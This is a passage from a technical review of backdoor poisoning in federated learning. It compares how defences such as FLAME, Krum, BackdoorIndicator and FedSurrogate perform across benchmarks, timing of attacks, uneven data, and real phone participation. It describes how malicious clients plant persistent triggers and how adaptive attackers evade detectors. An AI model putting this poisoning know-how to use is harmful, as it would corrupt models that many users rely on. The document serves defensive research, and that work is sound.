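The 2018 experiment planted each backdoor in a single round. Malicious clients that stay in the system can plant it again whenever the server selects them, including after the model has trained enough to retain it. Even if an early backdoor fades, these clients remain a threat.

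An early backdoor can also do harm before it fades. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that people may start using a model before it converges, if it is already accurate enough. A defence that learns from earlier rounds may also retain the malicious updates after their effect on the model has faded.

There is also evidence that damage early in training can be permanent. *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (Achille, Rovere and Soatto, 2019) found that networks first trained on blurred images remained less accurate even after long training on sharp ones. *Seizing Critical Learning Periods in Federated Learning* (Yan, Wang and Li, 2022) reported a similar sensitive phase in federated training, in which small errors affected final accuracy.

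Both findings concern accuracy, so they don't contradict the evidence that early backdoors fade. But they make it risky to assume that later honest training repairs all the damage, since a model could lose a backdoor completely and still be less accurate because of the early attack.

### The quiet period in BackFed

BackFed is the clearest example of a benchmark that begins with attack-free rounds. Its CIFAR-10 tests first train the model to 74% accuracy with 2,000 rounds of plain averaging, then run 300 more attack-free rounds with the defence switched on. For the next 300 rounds, ten of the 100 clients are malicious and attack whenever the server selects them. Training continues for another 300 rounds after the attack stops, to measure how long the backdoor lasts.

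The first malicious update therefore arrives after 2,300 clean rounds. An appendix gives round 2,001 as the start of the attack, which would fit the tests without a defence, since those need no adjustment period. Dao and colleagues say they attack after convergence because earlier papers did. They do not vary the length of either attack-free stage, so the benchmark cannot measure how much a defence benefits from these stages.

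The table gives results for five detectors. Each cell lists precision, recall and ASR, in per cent. Precision is the share of rejected updates that were malicious. Precision and recall cover only rounds with at least one malicious client, and ASR is the average over the last 30 rounds of the attack.

| Defence | Fixed patch | Divided patch | Rare images | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | – / – / 58 | – / – / 38 | – / – / 47 | – / – / 97 | – / – / 100 |
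| FLAME | 4 / 12 / 84 | 12 / 36 / 50 | 3 / 7 / 58 | 4 / 10 / 100 | 4 / 11 / 100 |
| DeepSight | 7 / 10 / 68 | 11 / 17 / 24 | 5 / 8 / 50 | 1 / 3 / 97 | 1 / 1 / 100 |
| FLDetector | 40 / 20 / 52 | 40 / 20 / 30 | 40 / 20 / 42 | 40 / 20 / 94 | 40 / 20 / 100 |
| BackdoorIndicator | 11 / 67 / 82 | 14 / 100 / 2 | 14 / 99 / 24 | 13 / 94 / 17 | 14 / 99 / 100 |
| Multi-Krum | 83 / 83 / 12 | 84 / 84 / 3 | 84 / 84 / 35 | 85 / 85 / 61 | 82 / 82 / 100 |

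In the "divided patch" attack, each malicious client trains on one piece of the trigger. The "rare images" attack uses unusual pictures as triggers instead of a patch. A3FL and IBA adjust the trigger to the current model.

### How to read the detection results

Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates closest to one another, scored far better than the rest, but the server was told how many malicious updates each round contained, which no real server knows. It rejected exactly that many, so precision and recall are equal in every cell of its row. Even with this number, Multi-Krum did badly on FEMNIST, where its recall was 26% against the fixed patch and 2% against rare images.

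Random guessing gives a baseline for the other detectors. When the server picks ten of 100 clients and ten of the 100 are malicious, the rounds with at least one attacker contain about 1.5 attackers on average. A detector that rejected clients at random in those rounds would therefore have a precision of about 15%.

FLAME, which groups similar updates and rejects the outliers, did much worse than guessing. Against the fixed patch, its precision and recall imply that it rejected about four of ten clients per round, and honest updates roughly four times as often as malicious ones. Attackers therefore made up a larger share of the accepted updates than they would have without FLAME, which probably helps explain why the ASR was 84%, compared with 58% under plain averaging. The learning rate may also have contributed, because Dao and colleagues set it to 0.1 only for methods that use one.

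BackdoorIndicator's high recall is misleading for a different reason. A recall of 99% or 100% with a precision of 14% means that the server rejected nearly every client, honest or not, so an ASR of 2% is unimpressive. On FEMNIST, BackdoorIndicator rejected 99.1% of honest updates in attack-free rounds, and accuracy was 61.3%, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging.

Li and Dai found much lower false positive rates in their own tests of BackdoorIndicator, so something in BackFed's settings or code was probably a poor fit for the method. Dao and colleagues themselves list implementation errors among the benchmark's possible weaknesses.

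FLDetector, which does learn from earlier rounds, had 40% precision and 20% recall against all five attacks. Exactly these figures would result if it had removed five clients, two of whom were among the ten attackers. Since the choice of attack made no difference, it may even have removed them during the quiet rounds, when there was no attack to detect. On FEMNIST, its precision was also nearly constant at about 10.5%, which is about what removing clients at random would give, since a tenth of them were malicious. FLDetector needs clients that take part in consecutive rounds, and few do in BackFed.

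The last column is a poor measure of how well any detector works. Dao and colleagues found that IBA's trigger worked on up to 60% of CIFAR-10 test images before the attackers had sent any malicious updates, because the trigger exploits features the model has already learned. Even a detector that rejected every malicious update could not have prevented that part of the ASR.

Some of the paper's written conclusions do not match its table. According to the text, Multi-Krum kept the ASR of the rare-image attack below 20%, but the table lists 35.4%. The text also describes A3FL and IBA as defeating every detector. In the table, BackdoorIndicator kept A3FL's ASR to 17.2%, but it did so by rejecting almost every client.

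A lack of clean history doesn't explain these failures, because every detector had 300 attack-free rounds to adjust. A mature model may have made the attacks easier. BackFed changes the detector's clean history and the model's maturity together, so its results can't show whether a detector would do better or worse without the attack-free rounds.

### A 600-round attack from round 430

In *TrojanDam*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2025) started the attack much earlier and ran it for longer. The server again picked ten of 100 clients per round, and the CIFAR-10 data was split fairly unevenly between clients (α = 0.9). In the main tests, one attacker took part in every round from round 430, usually for 600 rounds. The model was about 78% accurate at round 400 and later reached about 90%.

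Dai and Li, who had earlier designed BackdoorIndicator, report with their co-authors that it misses attacks in the earlier stages of training. In their example, the attack success rate had risen to 40% before detection became stable. This is probably because BackdoorIndicator's check works less well on a model that is still changing quickly. Contaminated history cannot be the cause, since BackdoorIndicator keeps no record of past rounds.

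The backdoor did not always disappear once detection had improved. The table gives the mean ASR over the last 20 rounds for one set of attacks, in which the attacker limits how far its model moves from the original. "No detection" means averaging with a cap on the size of each update.

| Backdoor | No detection | BackdoorIndicator | FreqFed | TrojanDam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern over the whole image | 79% | 43% | 80% | 10% |
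| Cars in front of striped walls | 65% | 52% | 69% | 18% |
| Rare images | 70% | 11% | 70% | 10% |
| Trigger that works on one class only | 96% | 1% | 92% | 1% |

BackdoorIndicator stopped two of the four backdoors almost completely, so starting early does not always defeat it. But the ASR of a faint-pattern attack reached 80% when the data were more uneven (α = 0.5) and the attacker used a higher learning rate. Dai and colleagues explain that such training erases the harmless backdoor that the check relies on.

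FreqFed, which looks for anomalies in the frequency components of updates, got worse at detecting malicious updates as the attack went on. In one example, it detected about 80% of them during the first 100 rounds. The ones it missed gradually changed the global model, and malicious updates then became harder to tell apart from honest ones.

The same decline occurred in a test with a divided trigger and four malicious clients among the ten in each round. FreqFed at first caught more than 90% of malicious updates. But even at 90%, one gets through every two or three rounds, and by round 600 the ASR had reached about 40%. The detection rate later fell below 80%, and the ASR rose above 90%. Stopping the test after 50 rounds would have shown FreqFed's high recall but not most of the rise in ASR.

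Dai and colleagues propose TrojanDam, a defence that does not try to detect attackers. In each round, the server first trains the model on unrelated images with random labels. This occupies parts of the network that backdoors tend to use and honest training rarely changes. Those parts remain in use when honest clients return their updates, which should counteract the malicious updates.

TrojanDam did best in most of the tests, but it only delays a persistent attacker. Dai and colleagues found that the ASR of one attack reached 35% at round 588 with 200 unrelated images and at round 2,104 with 800. The larger set also reduced main-task accuracy to 86.7%, compared with 90.2% without an attack.

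This study also starts with an attack-free period, though a shorter one than BackFed's. The server switches TrojanDam on at round 400 and the attack begins at round 430, so the defence has 30 attack-free rounds. Dai and colleagues did not start the attack earlier because honest updates are still large at that stage and backdoors take hold only weakly. That is a fair reason to expect a low ASR from an earlier attack, but it doesn't show how the defence would behave in those rounds, or what state it would be in by round 430 if the attacker had been present throughout.

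### When other tests start the attack

Evaluations of these defences use very different starting points.

| Evaluation | Round in which the attack starts | What happens before or at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Andreina and colleagues, main test | After 10,000 | A further 20 clean rounds or more fill the history |
| Dao and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 2,301 | The defence runs for the last 300 clean rounds |
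| Li and colleagues | 1,000 | The model is already well trained |
| Li and Dai | 400, 800 or 1,200 | The model trains without attackers |
| Dai and colleagues | 430 | TrojanDam runs for the last 30 clean rounds |
| Subramanian and colleagues, main test | 1, for four of six attacks | The server already holds a history of 50 clean rounds |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1, by default | Detection begins only at round 50 |
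| Lavond and colleagues | 1 | The defence starts with the attack |

The round number alone does not settle the matter, because a defence attacked in round 1 may already hold trusted history.

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Heyi Zhang, Yule Liu and colleagues, 2025) does not state the round in which its attacks begin, and it describes no attack-free period. It tests 15 attacks against 17 defences on two datasets, with two training algorithms and two ways of dividing the data, for a total of 2,040 combinations. The paper gives the number of training rounds, the learning rate and the batch size, and refers readers to its code for the settings of each attack and defence.

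The omission matters because some of its results conflict with those of the other two studies. FLAME was among the best defences it tested against data poisoning, with a mean ASR of 18% on CIFAR-10, compared with 58% for plain averaging. But FLAME increased the ASR of the fixed-patch attack from 58% to 84% in BackFed, and that of the faint-pattern attack from 79% to 89% in the tests by Dai and colleagues.

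Timing is only one possible explanation. In Heyi Zhang and colleagues' tests, every client took part in every round, and their average includes attacks that the other two studies did not use. FLAME also failed in both studies where the attack's starting round is known, round 430 in one and round 2,301 in the other, which suggests that the model's age was not FLAME's main problem. The three papers differ in too many ways for a comparison to separate these causes.

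### A test that varies the starting round

The clearest way to find out is to repeat one experiment, changing only the round in which the attack starts. Rounds 1, 51, 401 and 2,301 would cover the range in the literature. Every run should have the defence on from round 1 and use the same division of data, initial model and server learning rate. The attack should also last equally long in every run, preferably several hundred rounds.

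When the server selects clients at random, it might pick 30 malicious clients in the first 20 rounds of one attack and 15 in the first 20 rounds of another. The difference in ASR may then have nothing to do with when the attacks started. The experimenter can avoid this by fixing in advance how many attackers take part in each round, counted from the start of the attack, and using the same schedule for every starting round. Several random seeds are still necessary.

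Each run also needs a twin with plain averaging. Without it, the natural fading of early backdoors looks like a success of the defence. Imagine these results:

| Attack starts | ASR with plain averaging | ASR with the defence | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 25% | 20% | 15% |
| Round 2,301 | 90% | 5% | 95% |

When the attack started in round 1, the defence caught only 15% of the malicious updates. The ASR was only 20%, but it would have been little higher without the defence. When the attack started after a period of attack-free rounds, the same defence caught nearly all the malicious updates. Such a steep rise in recall with the starting round is the clearest sign that a defence depends on attack-free rounds.

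The dependence can also appear in the false positive rate. Before a defence has settled, it may catch attackers only by rejecting a large share of honest clients, as BackdoorIndicator did in BackFed. Testers should therefore report false positives for the same rounds as recall, including the rounds in which the defence was still collecting history, because the model is least protected then.

If a defence depends on an attack-free start, the next step is to find out why. For a defence that collects 50 rounds of history, the most useful comparison is between runs in which the attack starts at round 1 and at round 51. From round 51 onwards, both runs are under attack, their models have trained for equally long, and their defences have a full history, so the main difference is whether the first 50 rounds were clean.

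Suppose recall from round 51 is 90% whether the first 50 rounds were clean or attacked. The defence then only needed time, and the operator is exposed for a limited period. If recall is instead 90% after clean rounds but 40% after attacked ones, the defence depends on the clean rounds, and the operator must be able to guarantee them.

The 50 attacked rounds may also have left a backdoor in the model, which could make later attacks harder to detect even with a clean history. In a simulation, the experimenter can separate the two effects by combining the model from the clean run with the history from the attacked one. If recall stays low, the contaminated history is the cause.

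A further run can isolate the effect of the model's age. The clients train for 2,300 rounds with plain averaging, and then the defence and the attack start together. A defence that does well in this run but badly when both start in round 1 needs a mature model, but doesn't need to run for clean rounds before the attack. BackdoorIndicator should show this pattern if Dai and colleagues' account is right. A defence that does badly in both runs but well in BackFed's order, where the defence runs for 300 clean rounds before the attack, depends on those rounds.

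The full test takes 40 training runs, with four starting rounds, five seeds for each, and every combination run with and without the defence. BackFed needs less compute because it can reuse one pre-trained model for every defence. Researchers with less compute could compare an attack that starts at round 1 with one that starts just after the defence's own warm-up. These runs are short, and they cover the period in which a new system has no trusted earlier rounds.

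## Defences that compare only the updates of the current round

A server with no clean data and no trusted history can still assess each update by comparing it with the others from the same round. This requires enough honest clients in every round, and most methods also require those clients to send similar updates.

### Median, trimmed mean and Krum

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that averaging, like any rule that adds up the updates with fixed weights, cannot tolerate even one attacker. A single client who knows the other updates can set the total to any value.

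The coordinate-wise median replaces the average with the middle value, separately for each parameter. The trimmed mean sorts the n values of a parameter, drops the b lowest and the b highest, and averages the rest:

trimmed mean = (x₍b₊₁₎ + … + x₍n₋b₎) / (n − 2b)

Here x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest value. Both rules work only if fewer than half of the clients are malicious. *Secure Distributed On-Device Learning Networks With Byzantine Adversaries* (2019) notes that the trimmed mean also requires knowing how many clients are malicious, because b must be at least that number.

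Krum compares whole updates. It gives client i the score

s(i) = Σⱼ ‖Δᵢ − Δⱼ‖²

where the sum runs over the n − f − 2 updates closest to Δᵢ, and f is the number of malicious clients the server allows for. The update with the lowest score becomes the new global update. Krum leaves out the distant updates because two cooperating attackers could otherwise get one of theirs chosen. Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores, often with m = n − f.

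Suppose seven clients train a model with one parameter. Five honest clients send 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 1.2, which average 0.5, and two attackers send −0.7 and −0.6. With f = 2, Krum scores each client by the sum of squared distances to its three nearest neighbours, so the client that sent 0.3 scores 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.09.

| Update | −0.7 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
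| Krum score | 1.65 | 1.31 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 1.94 |

The plain average is 0.17. The median and Krum both give 0.3, and the trimmed mean with b = 2 gives 0.27. Multi-Krum with m = 5 gives 0.14, which is worse than the plain average, because it includes an attacker's update. That update has the fifth-lowest score because the two attackers are close to each other, whereas the honest client at 1.2 has no close neighbour. With m = 4, Multi-Krum would give 0.33.

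None of these rules recovers 0.5, because each one either discards the update of 1.2 or ignores its size. If the client that sent this update is the only one with examples of some class, the model will learn that class slowly or not at all.

Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee for Krum rules out such clients. It assumes that all honest updates are random draws from the same distribution, that 2f + 2 < n, and that

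η(n, f) · s < ‖g‖

Here g is the true gradient, s is the typical (root-mean-square) distance of an honest update from g, and η is a factor that depends on n and f. For ten clients with two attackers, η is 6, so s must be less than a sixth of the length of g. For 100 clients with 20 attackers, η rises to about 36, even though the share of attackers is the same. Gradients also shrink as training converges, so the condition eventually fails. The proof guarantees only that the model reaches a region where the loss is nearly flat.

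Practitioners mostly prefer Multi-Krum. The usual version picks all m updates at once, and it had no proof of robustness until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

### Norm clipping, FLAME, DeepSight and AlignIns

Norm clipping limits the length of each update Δᵢ without changing its direction. The server multiplies Δᵢ by min(1, C / ‖Δᵢ‖), where C is the maximum length. With C = 1, an update of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The server does not try to identify attackers, so it rejects no honest clients.

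The defender has to choose C, the limit on the length of each update. In *Hammer and Anvil*, Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out that a limit small enough to stop a determined attacker greatly reduces the model's accuracy. The obvious way to find a reasonable value is to record the lengths of honest updates in trial runs without attackers.

FLAME, which Nguyen and colleagues proposed in 2022, takes its limit from the round itself. It has three steps:

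1. The server measures the angle between each pair of models and looks for a cluster containing more than half of the clients. It rejects everyone outside that cluster.
2. It clips the remaining updates to the median length.
3. It adds random noise to the combined model, to weaken whatever is left of a backdoor.

The clustering algorithm, HDBSCAN, does not force every client into a group, so an isolated attacker stays outside. An isolated honest client does too.

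DeepSight, proposed by Rieger and colleagues in 2022, tries to infer what kind of data each client used. It estimates how varied each client's labels were from changes in the model's last layer, and treats clients with a narrow range as suspicious. It also feeds random inputs to the models and compares their outputs. The server then groups clients that seem to have similar data and removes groups with too many suspicious members. The grouping should protect honest clients with unusual data, but an honest client with only one class still looks much like an attacker training towards one class.

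AlignIns, by Xu and colleagues, gives each update two scores. The first is the cosine of the angle between the update and the global model. The second is the fraction of the client's most-changed parameters that moved in the same direction as in most clients' updates. The server rejects updates whose scores are too far from the round's median and clips the rest.

| Method | What someone must set | What the round must contain |
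|---|---|---|
| Median | Nothing | An honest majority |
| Trimmed mean | The number of attackers to allow for | An honest majority |
| Krum and Multi-Krum | The same number, and m for Multi-Krum | An honest majority with updates close together |
| Norm clipping | The maximum length | Honest updates of similar length |
| FLAME | The amount of noise | An honest majority with updates in similar directions |
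| DeepSight | Cutoffs for suspicious models and groups | An honest majority, mostly with varied labels |
| AlignIns | Cutoffs for both scores | An honest majority that agrees on the largest changes |

An attacker who knows these requirements can get around them. Fenaux and colleagues tested seven defences, including norm clipping, Krum and FLAME. Attackers who knew the defence and could see the honest clients' updates defeated all seven while controlling at most four of 20 clients.

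### An error that no rule can remove

Better aggregation rules can reduce the influence of malicious clients, but they can't eliminate it when honest clients' updates differ. Suppose ten clients, two of them malicious, train a model with one parameter. Eight clients send 0 and two send 1.

Suppose ten clients, two of them attackers, each send the server one number, and eight send 0 while two send 1. If the attackers sent the 1s, the honest average is 0. If the attackers are among the eight that sent 0, then six honest clients sent 0 and two sent 1, so the honest average is 0.25. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases. If it outputs one of these averages, it is off by 0.25 in the other case, and any value between them is wrong in both cases.

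Bareilles and colleagues measure this with a robustness coefficient κ*. For any set of updates, take the squared distance between the rule's result and the honest average, and divide it by the variance of the honest updates (their mean squared distance from their own average). The coefficient is the largest value this ratio can reach. For any rule that keeps it finite,

κ* ≥ f / (n − 2f)

where n is the number of clients and f the number of malicious ones. Allouah and colleagues had proved a bound of this form in 2023. The example reaches it exactly. A rule with a finite coefficient must answer 0, because the honest clients in the first case agree perfectly. In the second case the squared error is 0.0625 and the honest variance is 0.1875, and their ratio is 1/3, which equals 2 / (10 − 4).

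With ten clients, the minimum coefficient is 0.13 for one attacker, 0.33 for two, 0.75 for three and 2 for four, and no rule works against five. The known rules have larger coefficients than this minimum. For two attackers, the formulas of Bareilles and colleagues give a coefficient between 1.0 and 7.8 for Krum and between 1.3 and 4.4 for Multi-Krum with m = 8.

In 2022, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, who introduced centred clipping, proved a related limit that applies to the whole of training. If δ is the fraction of malicious clients and ζ² is the mean squared distance of honest clients' gradients from their average, then no algorithm, however many rounds it runs, can guarantee a final model whose squared gradient is smaller than a constant times δζ². The limit disappears only if there are no attackers (δ = 0) or the honest clients' gradients agree (ζ = 0).

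These results concern how far attackers can move the model, whatever their purpose. They do not prove that a backdoor will succeed whenever some error remains. However, even a small error may be enough for a backdoor, because it may need only a small change that attackers repeat every round.

### Extra conditions when the server samples clients

When the server picks only some clients per round, n and f in these bounds count the clients and attackers sampled in that round, so f varies from round to round. Allouah and colleagues addressed this in 2024 by requiring a sample large enough that, with high probability, no round in the run has more attackers than the rule can tolerate.

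Let b be the malicious share of all clients and a the share that the rule tolerates in a sample, with b < a < 1/2. For T rounds and a desired probability p, a standard tail bound shows that a sample of size n̂ is large enough if

n̂ ≥ ln(T / (1 − p)) / D, where D = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b))

For b = 10%, a = 30%, 2,000 rounds and p = 99%, this gives 80 clients per round. Raising a to 40% halves the sample to 40 clients but weakens the guarantee, because the minimum robustness coefficient rises from 0.75 to 2.

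Malinovsky and colleagues designed a method that tolerates some rounds in which every sampled client is malicious. The server clips the change in each client's gradient from one model to the next, using a limit that depends on how far the model has just moved, so such a round can do only limited damage. The method still needs occasional rounds that sample enough clients to ensure an honest majority.

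### Nine defences on six kinds of uneven data

The theory implies that uneven data should weaken these defences, but it doesn't predict how uneven the data must be before a backdoor gets past them. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with nine detectors in *Breaking the Illusion*. Some compare only the current round's updates, while others, such as FLTrust and FLDetector, also use clean data or earlier rounds. The server picked 25 of 100 clients per round, and 30% were malicious. The main attack divided the trigger among the malicious clients.

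The six kinds of uneven data were:

- two or three classes per client;
- class shares drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, with α = 0.1 or 0.5;
- images with more noise for some clients than for others;
- handwriting by different people;
- different amounts of data per client;
- loan records divided by US state, which differ in both amount and content.

Ye and colleagues counted a defence as successful if the ASR fell below 20% and main-task accuracy dropped by no more than three percentage points. A recall above 95% was generally enough for success. The table shows how each defence did on the simulated splits, which had uneven classes, noise or amounts of data.

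| Defence | Where it succeeded | Where it failed, with the ASR |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Most settings | α = 0.1 (91.87%) |
| FreqFed | Most settings | α = 0.1 (93.45%) |
| FLDetector | Most settings, judged by recall | α = 0.1 (96.3%) |
| FLShield | Most settings | α = 0.1 and two classes per client (above 93%) |
| FoolsGold | Noise, different amounts of data | Uneven classes (above 92%) |
| CrowdGuard | Noise | Uneven classes, different amounts of data (above 90%) |
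| FL-Defender | None | Uneven classes (above 95%) |
| Multi-Metrics | Few or none | Most settings (generally above 90%) |
| FLTrust | Few or none | Most settings (above 92%, with a recall of about 45% to 55%) |

Ye and colleagues judged FLDetector by recall because the backdoor enters the model before FLDetector has enough history, and the attack success rate (ASR) then takes a long time to fall.

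Differences in class mix did by far the most damage, while noise made almost no difference. An honest client with mostly frog pictures trains a model that tends to predict "frog", much like a model with a backdoor that targets the frog class. FoolsGold failed because the malicious clients' data also differ, so their updates no longer resemble one another.

FLAME stopped working on CIFAR-10 when α fell below about 0.4. On CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but many more images and greater variety, the defences failed in almost every setting. FLShield failed there even with evenly distributed data. On the loan records, only FL-Defender and FoolsGold succeeded, probably because the states had similar shares of each outcome.

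An aggressive attack can be an easy test for a detector. The defences generally did better when attackers poisoned more of their data or trained for longer, because the malicious updates then stood out more. With two classes per client, FoolsGold failed when attackers poisoned 20% of their data but succeeded at 40% and 50%.

In the most extreme experiment, each honest client held a single class, and the attackers gave wrong labels to unusual images. Every client therefore trained the model to assign one label to images that no other client had, and neither the server nor the other clients could tell which labels were right. Only FoolsGold stopped this attack. It worked because the malicious clients had similar data, but Ye and colleagues add that attackers could easily disguise that similarity.

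### How many honest clients the defences reject

A defence can achieve a low ASR while excluding many honest clients. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) compared eight defences, including its own. All 20 clients, four of them malicious, took part in each of the 100 rounds, and the data were moderately uneven (α = 0.5). The table gives some results for CIFAR-10 under an attack in which every malicious client uses the whole trigger.

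| Defence | Recall | False positive rate | ASR | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | – | – | 99.8% | 90.3% |
| FedSurrogate | 99.8% | 9.1% | 1.6% | 87.9% |
| FLAME | 99.8% | 31.9% | 1.9% | 83.2% |
| AlignIns | 33.5% | 40.3% | 87.8% | 87.8% |
| FoolsGold | 62.0% | 42.1% | 70.4% | 87.3% |
| FLShield | 12.5% | 9.3% | 99.7% | 90.1% |

AlignIns rejected a larger share of honest clients than of malicious ones. Both AlignIns and FoolsGold missed the backdoor when the data was moderately uneven, but with evenly distributed data, the same attack's ASR was only 0.2% against AlignIns and 0.3% against FoolsGold.

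FLAME's false positive rate was between 31% and 32% for every attack on all four datasets, which ranged from simple digits to CIFAR-100. Abacha and colleagues attribute this to uneven data, but a rate that hardly changes suggests another cause. FLAME looks for a cluster of more than half the clients, which means at least 11 of 20. If it usually keeps exactly 11 clients, all honest, it rejects five of the 16 honest clients, or 31.25%. In that case, an operator would lose a similar share of honest clients even with fairly even data.

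The effect of those losses on accuracy depends on how evenly the data is spread across clients. On CIFAR-10, FLAME's average accuracy was 3.6 percentage points below plain averaging with evenly spread data and 6.8 points below with unevenly spread data. The noise FLAME adds may account for part of both gaps.

FedSurrogate finds the five layers in which clients' updates differ most and clusters the clients on those layers alone. It then checks both groups with a second score, moving some clients out of the trusted group and others into it. For clients it still considers malicious, it replaces the suspicious layers with those of the most similar trusted client and reduces the weight of the result to 0.3, so a wrongly flagged client keeps some influence on the model.

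FedSurrogate's second score is a running average over the rounds in which a client appears. The method can start without any history, but it has to recognise returning clients, so it does not rely only on the current round. In the paper's tests, which used up to 100 clients, every client took part in every round, so the results do not cover phones that rarely return.

Across the three main attacks and four datasets, FedSurrogate's false positive rate was between 1.1% and 9.1%, and its ASR stayed below 2.1%. Several features of the tests probably helped:

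- Malicious clients trained for five passes per round and honest ones for two. Ye and colleagues found that longer malicious training makes detection easier.
- Abacha and colleagues chose the method's main threshold by measuring recall and false positives in runs with known attackers. At a threshold of 0.1, FedSurrogate rejected 24.7% of honest clients, compared with 3.7% at the chosen value of 0.4. An operator can do this only in simulation.
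- In most tests 20% of clients were malicious. The ASR rose to 15% with 40% malicious clients and to 75% with 45%, although honest clients were still in the majority.

An attack that concentrates on a few layers also raised the false positive rate on CIFAR-10 to 16.4%, though the backdoor still failed.

Abacha and colleagues write that honest clients score high on the second score, but their algorithm contradicts this by returning low-scoring clients to the trusted group. Anyone using the method should work from the published code.

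FLShield's results are harder to explain. Ye and colleagues rank it among the three best defences, but in Abacha and colleagues' tests it missed most attackers, and the ASR on CIFAR-10 was 97% despite evenly distributed data. FLAME did well in both studies but worse than guessing in the BackFed benchmark. Dao and colleagues built BackFed partly because of inconsistent experimental settings, and a ranking from a single study is weak grounds for choosing a defence.

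### How uneven the data were when newer methods succeeded

Ye and colleagues conclude that detecting malicious clients before combining their updates cannot protect federated learning from backdoors, and that better detectors will help only slightly. They suggest that clients keep part of the model private or fine-tune it on their own data. But they also recommend FLAME, FreqFed and FLShield where data are only mildly uneven. Their experiments support this narrower advice better than the general conclusion, since several detectors worked at α = 0.5.

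Most newer papers that report success with uneven data test only up to about that level of unevenness. FedSurrogate used α = 0.5, as did Fenaux and colleagues, who combine FLAME, Krum or Multi-Metrics with fine-tuning on clean data at the server. Their three best combinations remained "undefeated" with eight malicious clients out of 20, but they counted any ASR below 50% as a successful defence. The three ASRs were 13%, 20% and 38%, and the last would clearly fail Ye and colleagues' standard.

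*FedBAP* (2025) reports low ASRs at settings of 0.9 and 0.5, but on a scale where 1.0 means evenly distributed data. These are not Dirichlet values, so its 0.5 cannot be compared with α = 0.5 elsewhere. According to *Buffer is All You Need* (2025), FLTrust, FLDetector, FLAME and FreqFed had each been tested on only one kind of uneven data. The paper tests its own defence, FLBuff, on five, which is a real improvement in breadth, although the number of kinds does not show how severe each was.

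Even Dirichlet α values may not be comparable between papers. Ye and colleagues divide each class among the clients, so a small α gives clients very different amounts of data as well as different class mixes. Other researchers draw a class mix for each client and can keep the amounts equal. Having both kinds of unevenness may partly explain why even the best detectors failed at α = 0.1 in Ye and colleagues' setup.

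None of these newer results shows a detector working from updates alone at α = 0.1. The best evidence against Ye and colleagues' general conclusion is SURA, which also rejects clients before combining their updates and stopped the backdoors on CIFAR-100 at α = 0.1. But SURA relies on clean images and attack-free development runs, so its success is evidence that a little trusted data can help where comparing updates alone has failed.

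## Who takes part in real cross-device training

Most of the experiments described so far simulate between 20 and 100 clients, and each client takes part many times. Companies that train models on phones report populations in the millions, and a typical phone may take part only once or twice in a training run. This is a problem for defences that have to recognise returning clients. It also limits what an operator can learn from a test with an attacker in every round.

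### Published participation figures

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes Google's system for Android phones, which then served about ten million daily active devices across several applications. Up to 10,000 devices took part at the same time, but a typical round used a few hundred, because larger rounds brought diminishing gains in training speed. A phone trained only while it was idle, charging and on an unmetered network such as Wi-Fi, and it stopped if any of these conditions changed. It also needed a recent version of Android and at least 2 GB of memory. The server picked at random from the phones that had reported they were ready and gave the others a time to try again.

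One of these models predicted the next word on Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. Its training took 3,000 rounds over five days and used data from 1.5 million users, an average of 500 per round. If the 1.5 million are all different people, hardly anyone took part twice.

Rounds could also be small. Yang, Andrew and colleagues (2018), in *Applied Federated Learning*, trained a model that decides when Gboard should show a search suggestion. They aimed for 100 phones per round but started with as few as 80. They accepted a round if 80% of the phones that started it reported back within two minutes, so 64 phones could be enough.

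By 2023 some of Google's rounds were much larger. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives figures for 20 training runs, each for one language and region, with at least 6,500 devices in every round. Google used such large rounds because it adds noise during training, and a model can tolerate more noise when each round has more devices. The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that the model reveals little about any one person. The estimated populations ranged from 0.83 million devices for Portugal to 16.6 million for Brazil, and training took between 430 and 3,600 rounds.

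Meta's population was larger still, at about 100 million devices. *Papaya* (Huba, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) describes training a language model on them, with 130 to 2,600 devices training at once. Apple also trains models on its customers' devices. *Private Federated Learning In Real World Application* (2025) describes one that picks the app to handle a request to the virtual assistant, based on the apps the user normally chooses.

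| Source | Population | Devices per round | What limits a quick return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2018 | Phones set to US or Canadian English | 100, or at least 80 | A minimum delay set by the server |
| Bonawitz and colleagues, 2019 | About 10 million active per day, over several applications | A few hundred | A reconnection time suggested by the server |
| Huba and colleagues, 2021 | About 100 million | 130 to 2,600 training at once | The device's own record of past participation |
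| Xu and colleagues, 2023 | 0.83 to 16.6 million per model | At least 6,500 | A timer on the device, set to between 48 and 144 hours |

### Day, night and dropped connections

Most people charge their phones at night, so most training happens then. In a mainly American population, Bonawitz and colleagues saw four times as many devices taking part at the busiest time of day as at the quietest. In the 2018 search-suggestion project, most rounds finished around midnight and very few around noon.

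The phones that train at noon also differ from those that train at night. Yang and colleagues suspected that some were older phones whose batteries needed charging during the day. Others were in and around India, where it was evening and many phones come set to US English. As a result, the model's loss tended to rise during the day and fall at night.

This is a problem for a defence that learns what is normal from recent rounds. Rounds for Google's 2019 next-word model took about two and a half minutes each. At that pace, a history of 20 rounds covers less than an hour, and one of 50 covers about two hours. A defence whose history contains only midnight rounds might flag the arrival of daytime phones as an attack. A tester could check for this by simulating a population whose make-up changes over the day.

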